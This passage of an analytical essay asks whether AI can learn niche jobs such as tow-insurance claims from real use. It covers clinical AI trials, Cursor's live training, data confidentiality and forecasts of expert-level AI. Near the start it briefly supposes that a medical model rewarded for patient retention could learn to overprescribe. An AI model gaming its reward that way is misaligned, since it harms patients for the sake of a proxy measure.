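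Better records and decisions don't always lead to better outcomes either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) followed the first study with a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics. The tool again used GPT-4o, and the researchers added no incentives to use it. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result slightly favoured the tool but was still consistent with no effect.

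Clinicians often disregarded good advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the reviewers judged 92% of the tool's recommendations safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. A better model would have had a limited effect on the remaining cases.

Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Patients may have been more satisfied when they left with the drugs they wanted. A medical model rewarded whenever a patient didn't go elsewhere could therefore learn to overprescribe.

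### Self-driving cars

Real-world experience helped machines learn to drive competently on their own, at least in certain cities. Before Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, its cars had driven millions of miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over, and billions of miles in simulation. Engineers could record a cyclist swerving in front of a car, then rerun it in simulation with the cyclist closer or the car going faster.

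Waymo's success shows that a system can gather real experience before it is good enough to work alone. An insurer could do the same by having an adjuster approve every letter the model drafts. Because Waymo's cars had both kinds of experience, their success doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

The rest would be harder to copy in niche professions. The rules of the road and the physics of braking are much the same for every car in a city, so a fleet can pool the data from its cars. A collision is also obvious at once, whereas the closed file on an overpaid tow claim looks like any other.

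### How much feedback a small field can produce

If a field has 5,000 practitioners who each complete 20 tasks a day with an AI system, and every task produces one signal, such as an accepted or corrected draft, the field produces 100,000 signals a day. Cursor receives 400 million requests a day. The field would need about 11 years to produce that many signals.

That comparison makes the field look worse off than it is. Tab runs on almost every keystroke and often shows nothing, so many of its requests produce no signal, while a supervisor's corrections to a professional's draft may contain dozens of separate judgements. Composer is a fairer comparison because it also does whole tasks. If each of the field's 100,000 daily tasks takes 10,000 tokens, the field produces a billion tokens a day. It could then supply the billions of tokens used in one of Composer's training cycles in several days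 instead of five hours.

Tow insurance is far smaller than even a profession with 5,000 members. At 300 claims a year and 20,000 tokens per claim, it would take about 167 years to produce a billion tokens. Cursor's method wouldn't work at that scale. A tow insurer would need a method that learns from far fewer examples, such as external memory or self-distillation.

It would also have trouble finding out whether an update had helped. Suppose users keep 70% of a model's drafts, and a new version raises this to about 71.6%, the same 2.28% relative increase as in Composer's test. A company would need to compare around 13,000 drafts from each version to detect this difference reliably. The field with 5,000 practitioners could do this in a few hours, but tow insurers would need 87 years, so they could detect only very large improvements or mistakes.

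Slow outcomes are also a problem because Cursor's method needs responses to the current version of the model. Cursor gets them within hours, but if an arbitrator rules on a tow claim after three years, the insurer will probably have replaced its model several times since handling the claim. The ruling could still become a note or a training example, but it wouldn't be feedback on the current model. It would also have the weakness that Kahneman and Klein found in slow feedback to human experts, since so much else could have affected the result.

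Some specialised work produces quick corrections. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026) discusses invoice coding, in which an accounts clerk assigns each bill to the right account and property in the company's books. The codes almost never appear on the invoice, because the supplier doesn't know them, and different clerks code similar invoices differently. When an accountant corrects the system's choice, she provides a training example as part of her ordinary work. The paper is an opinion piece with no measurements, but invoice coding seems well suited to learning from use because it is frequent and a person can check a code in seconds. However, a company with ten years of coded invoices already has a large set of examples, so it could train a model before deploying it.

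### Data that a developer can't have

The volume calculation assumes that one developer receives everything the field produces, but client contracts and confidentiality duties will prevent the developer from receiving much of it.

Under Fin's current terms, Intercom trains its models on past customer-service conversations after removing identifying details, but it automatically excludes three groups of customers. The first group has business associate agreements, the contracts that American health-privacy law requires when a supplier handles patients' records. The other two are customers whose data Intercom hosts in Europe or Australia and customers it had already allowed to opt out. A hospital could therefore use a model that had learned from shops and games companies but not from other hospitals with such agreements.

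Consent requirements also reduce the data available. The first Penda study lost 22% of otherwise eligible visits because the patients hadn't agreed to the clinics' general consent form. Law firms face a stricter requirement. They generally need a client's permission to disclose the client's affairs, so they can't simply trade their files for a discount from a developer.

Removing names works reasonably well when thousands of people ask how to reset a password, but it works badly for tow claims because the details can identify the case. If only one floating dry dock crossed the Indian Ocean in a given year and arrived with buckled plating, anyone in the trade would recognise the claim. If the insurer also removed the route, vessel type and damage, little would be left for a model to learn from. Insurers may also worry that a shared model would reveal to a competitor or a tug owner how little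 they would accept to settle a claim.

An insurer could avoid these risks by keeping its lessons in private notes or a private set of added weights. But then each firm's model learns only from that firm's claims. If a dozen insurers split 300 claims a year equally, each model has 25 to learn from. That might be enough for it to learn one firm's habits, but probably not the trade.

### Why coding's lead settles little

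AI has advanced further in programming than in most other professional work. Feedback could explain this lead, since programming tools collect more of it than almost any other kind of tool. But the lead could also come from programming's supply of replayable tasks, which is the largest of any field, or from the enormous amount of public code available for pretraining.

Cursor's own account suggests that replayable tasks matter more than live training. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated environments have worked very well and are unusually easy to make realistic for code. They report that live training improved their two measures of quality by only 2% or 3%. However, small gains can add up when a company releases several versions a day, and Cursor hasn't published the total.

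Other fields have tasks that are easy to replay or plenty of data from real use, but not both. Set problems in research mathematics are easy to replay, and models learned to solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 within 14 months, even though few professional mathematicians were correcting their proofs at work. Customer service is nearly the reverse. It produces millions of conversations a week, but nobody can replay the same conversation with the same annoyed customer a thousand times. Training on real conversations put Apex only two points ahead of the best general models.

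Both comparisons suggest that replayable tasks are the main cause, but other factors may have affected both. Many of the issues Fin fails to resolve may need a person's approval, such as refunds, which would leave any model little room to improve. The developers of general models may also have trained them on sessions from their own users.

Cursor could test the question more directly by training one copy of Composer on live sessions, spending the same amount to train another on new simulated tasks, and giving both to real users. If the copy trained on live sessions did much better, that would be good evidence that models learn something from real use that they don't learn from simulation, at least in programming. The company could then repeat the test with progressively fewer live sessions to find the point at which the advantage disappears.

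## Forecasts of expert-level performance

A forecast of expert-level AI needs a date, a probability and a milestone, but people often quote only the date. "AI can do an accountant's job" might mean passing the exams, completing one tax return, or keeping a firm's books for a year with nobody checking. Published dates range from 2026 to after 2050, largely because forecasters use different milestones. Some of the remaining variation comes from their assumptions about learning on the job.

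### Forecasts that treat learning on the job as the obstacle

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI would have to find receipts on various websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. He thought AI was about as good at using computers as GPT-2 had been at language, and it took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

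The second milestone, which he put at 2032, was AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to build this, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so he thought another seven years might be enough.

So even Patel expected AI to do a week of skilled office work about four years before it could learn a job the way people do. Some of the tow adjuster's work, such as chasing a shipyard for missing thickness readings, is like the tax job. Knowing which surveyors to distrust is closer to the editor's job, and on Patel's dates AI would be able to do that later.

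If neither milestone arrived on time, Patel expected a long wait. Developers had been increasing training compute more than fourfold each year, and he thought they couldn't sustain that pace after 2030. He therefore expected the chance of AGI in any given year to fall sharply in the 2030s.

In December 2025, Patel predicted that in 2026 a leading company would release something it called continual learning, but that the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years, arriving between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. That range includes his earlier date. He gave no probability. He also expected AGI within a decade or two, defining it there as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

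His June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. An AI works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or thumbs down. If it's a thumbs up, the developer trains what the AI learned into the model's weights. Patel again gave no probability. An early version in 2027 is compatible with a human-level one in the 2030s, but he also imagined that AI would improve mainly through real use by the end of 2027. In December he had expected only "significant progress" on continual learning by 2030, so he seems to have become more optimistic.

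Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks useful AI agents are about a decade away. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the estimate was a feeling based on 15 years of watching predictions in the field. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi replied that a decade seemed like an eternity. He suggested that Karpathy might be setting the standard for an agent so high that only full AGI would meet it.

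### Forecasts that expect it to be solved or unnecessary

In his February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI companies would have "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches the best human experts in most intellectual fields. He thinks such AI may not need continual learning.

Amodei's and Patel's dates are closer than one would expect from their arguments. Amodei's ten-year forecast runs to early 2036, and Patel thinks AI will more likely than not be able to learn on the job by then. They disagree more about the next few years and about whether models need to learn on the job at all.

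Amodei's colleagues Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic, have made bolder predictions. According to Transformer, Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He and Bricken had told Patel in 2025 that reliable computer-use agents would arrive by the end of 2026. They said a user could tell an agent to "go do my taxes", and it would go through her email and orders, collect invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the return.

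Bricken also made the clearest claim that continual learning is unnecessary. He said that even if AI progress stopped completely, data on white-collar tasks would be so easy for companies to collect that we should expect those tasks to be automated within five years. Patel replied that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models still couldn't build up context. Neither forecast can be tested directly, because AI progress has continued.

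Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expects continual learning to arrive soon after AI can automate its own development. In a 2025 comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he said he expected AI to surpass the best programmers in early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. He gave a 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

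In his comment on the same essay, Greenblatt also gives 2032 as his rough median for "things going crazy", an imprecise milestone. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people's sample efficiency on the job. Patel doubts that they could happen in that order.

### What had been released by December 2026

Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as "satisfying". Bing Liu set a strict standard for human-level learning, telling Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting what it already knew.

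No product released by December 2026 appears to meet that standard. Cursor's Composer comes close in one respect, because its weights change every few hours in response to real work. But Cursor's engineers choose the data and the rewards, and all users get the same model. Assistants such as OpenAI's Dots carry information from one task to another, which is useful but much less than Liu asks for. Anthropic emphasised gains in coding, reasoning and vision when it released its newest model that November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

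Douglas's prediction was wrong for niche fields, because in December 2026 a tow insurer couldn't buy a model that would learn the job from its adjusters as a new employee does. He could fairly reply that he never promised Liu's version, or that companies have better systems they haven't released.

The tax forecast from Douglas and Bricken also looks too early. In autumn 2026, the best models completed fewer than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and did far worse on Surge AI's professional tax assignments. Most people's tax returns are much simpler than those assignments, but an agent that fails most of its computer tasks isn't reliable.

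Both predictions came from people at a leading company and looked no more than about 18 months ahead. AI researchers responding to surveys have tended to err in the opposite direction. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2060. A year later, the median was 2047.

### Forecasts with no stated view on learning

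Other forecasts give a date without specifying how AI would learn the work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. AI Impacts surveys published researchers, and the website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* extrapolates from models' test scores.

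| Source | Milestone | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task | 2042 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general AI system" that passes a long Turing test and other tests, and assembles a complicated model car | October 2032 |
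| General-Purpose AI Policy Lab | Matching top human performers on technical and scientific tests | October 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. If it does arrive by then, there is an even chance that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. This is rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the experts' unconditional 50% date must be some years after 2050.

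The 2027 date is for a much narrower milestone, matching top performers' scores on tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed AI models and groups of people on one scale, based on their scores in the same tests. Average people were at 0.55, experts in a subject at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. On the lab's trend line, the leading models passed the average person in December 2022 and the expert in May 2025, a climb of 1.99 points in 29 months. Top performers are another 1.99 points above experts, so at the same rate the models would reach them in October 2027.

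The lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028, but this omits uncertainty about the level of top performers on the scale. That level is based on two scores, one by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one by a leading player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. If the level is wrong by half a point, the forecast date moves by about seven months, putting it outside the interval.

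The lab warns that scoring at an expert's level doesn't mean a model can replace the expert, because tests leave out the ambiguity and prolonged work of a real job. It also excluded eight of its 38 tests because they are easy for people but hard for models. Excluding them makes sense for comparing technical knowledge, but a tow adjuster also needs skills that people find easy.

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it has reached a milestone. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. Mollick defined AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, which he said excluded most actual jobs. In Hong's tests, the same model fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but both assessments can be right because they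 use different standards.

A forecast quoted on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough by 2027 to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One reader challenged the forecaster to bet on whether employment in those fields would fall by 5% by the end of 2027. The forecaster could be right about AI's abilities and still lose that bet, because firms may take years to hand over work that AI can already do.

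### The average job, every job and a niche job

As an invented example, suppose AI becomes competent in 500 desk occupations at different times, and the dates follow a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of three years. AI could then do half the occupations by 2030, but the last would probably come about three standard deviations later, around 2039. Two forecasters who agree about every occupation could therefore give dates nine years apart if one is predicting when AI can do half of them and the other when it can do all of them.

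The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires AI to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in one field could delay it. Tow adjusting could be that field, if it counts as an occupation. A model could meet the standard of a qualified tow adjuster years before it is better than 90% of them.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second milestone shouldn't come 69 years after the first. Researchers may have thought of more obstacles when they imagined whole jobs, or they may find such distant dates hard to judge.

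Physical work also pushes back any forecast date that covers all occupations. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. These limits have little effect on the tow adjuster, who can hire a diver to inspect a hull.

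AI could become competent in a niche occupation early or late. A programmer who works in a language only one company uses may get competent AI help well before the average office worker, because a compiler can check the model's attempts. Competent help with tow insurance will probably come late, because few decisions in that field are as easy to check.

None of these forecasters gives a date for a field as small as tow claims, but their assumptions imply very different ones. If Amodei is right, general models will become competent at tow claims at about the same time as at other office work. If Patel is right, tow insurers may have to wait for AI that learns on the job, which he gave even odds of arriving by 2032, and then for it to gain experience. An insurer with 25 claims a year might need several years to give it much experience. A developer could also spend $2 million next year on practice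 tasks for tow claims, but nobody can predict that decision by extrapolating a trend.

### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. For forecasting progress on the index, this rate is a better starting point than the length of task that AI can complete, which forecasters often extrapolate. Their method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded on the index's long projects at least as often as on its short ones.

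The Center also claims the score doubles every three months, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. That describes the past year well but can't continue, because two more doublings from November's best score of 41.3% would bring it to 165%. Log-odds avoid this problem. If *p* is the success rate, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). They can rise forever without *p* reaching 100%, so a straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in the success rate.

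Using only the scores from October 2025 and July 2026, the calculation is:

1. A success rate of 2.5% has log-odds of ln(0.025 / 0.975) = −3.66.
2. A success rate of 15.8% has log-odds of ln(0.158 / 0.842) = −1.67.
3. The rise is 1.99 in about eight months, or roughly 0.249 a month.
4. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. Getting there from −1.67 takes 1.67 / 0.249 = 6.7 months, which means about the end of January 2027.
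5. A success rate of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Getting there takes 3.87 / 0.249, or about 15.6 months, which means late October 2027.

Newer scores have fallen on both sides of the line. The line predicts 26% for late September 2026, but the best score for any model released by then was 21.3%, from Claude Opus 5.5, which came out that month. For 10 November, the line predicts 34%, but Claude Fable 5.2, released the day before, scored 41.3%.

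Repeating the calculation with each of these scores as the end point changes the dates:

| Second score used | Monthly rise in log-odds | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8%, July 2026 | 0.249 | End of January 2027 | October 2027 |
| 21.3%, September 2026 | 0.214 | March 2027 | February 2028 |
| 41.3%, November 2026 | 0.265 | December 2026 | August 2027 |

A single new model therefore brought the 90% date forward by about six months. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as the runner-up, Opus 5.5, so the latest forecast depends heavily on one company's product.

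### Why these dates are fragile

Any two points lie on a straight line, so the first calculation can't show whether log-odds rise steadily. Some of the improvement must also have come from the extra time and better tools that the agents had by July 2026.

If the new conditions alone doubled the first score to 5%, better models would account for a rise of only 1.27 in log-odds over the eight months, or 0.159 a month. At that rate, the success rate would reach 50% in late May 2027 and 90% in July 2028, nine months later than in the original calculation. The Center for AI Safety could replace this guess with a measurement by rerunning the October 2025 agent under the new conditions.

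Chance also affects the 90% date, because the first agent's 2.5% score represents only six of 240 projects. If it had completed nine, the date would move to early 2028, and if it had completed four, to August 2027. The 22 projects missing from Fable 5's first evaluation matter less. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all of them, which would delay the 90% date by only about a month.

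The straight line also assumes that the remaining projects will be no harder for AI than the log-odds trend implies. Models do best at sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data, according to Welingelichte Kringen. They have the most trouble when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. The Center for AI Safety also lists transcribing music and testing real-time games as difficult. The success rate could level off at 70% or 80% if a few such skills improve slowly.

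Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work suggest that models can succeed at freelance projects well before they are competent in a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the points on Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.2 then scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, up from Fable 5.1's 17.9%, but it still didn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

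In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. This is a cautious forecast, given that he works almost entirely on a computer and his colleagues study AI and know how to use it. The index measures far too little for a tow insurer to treat "90% by October 2027" as a forecast for its own claims department.
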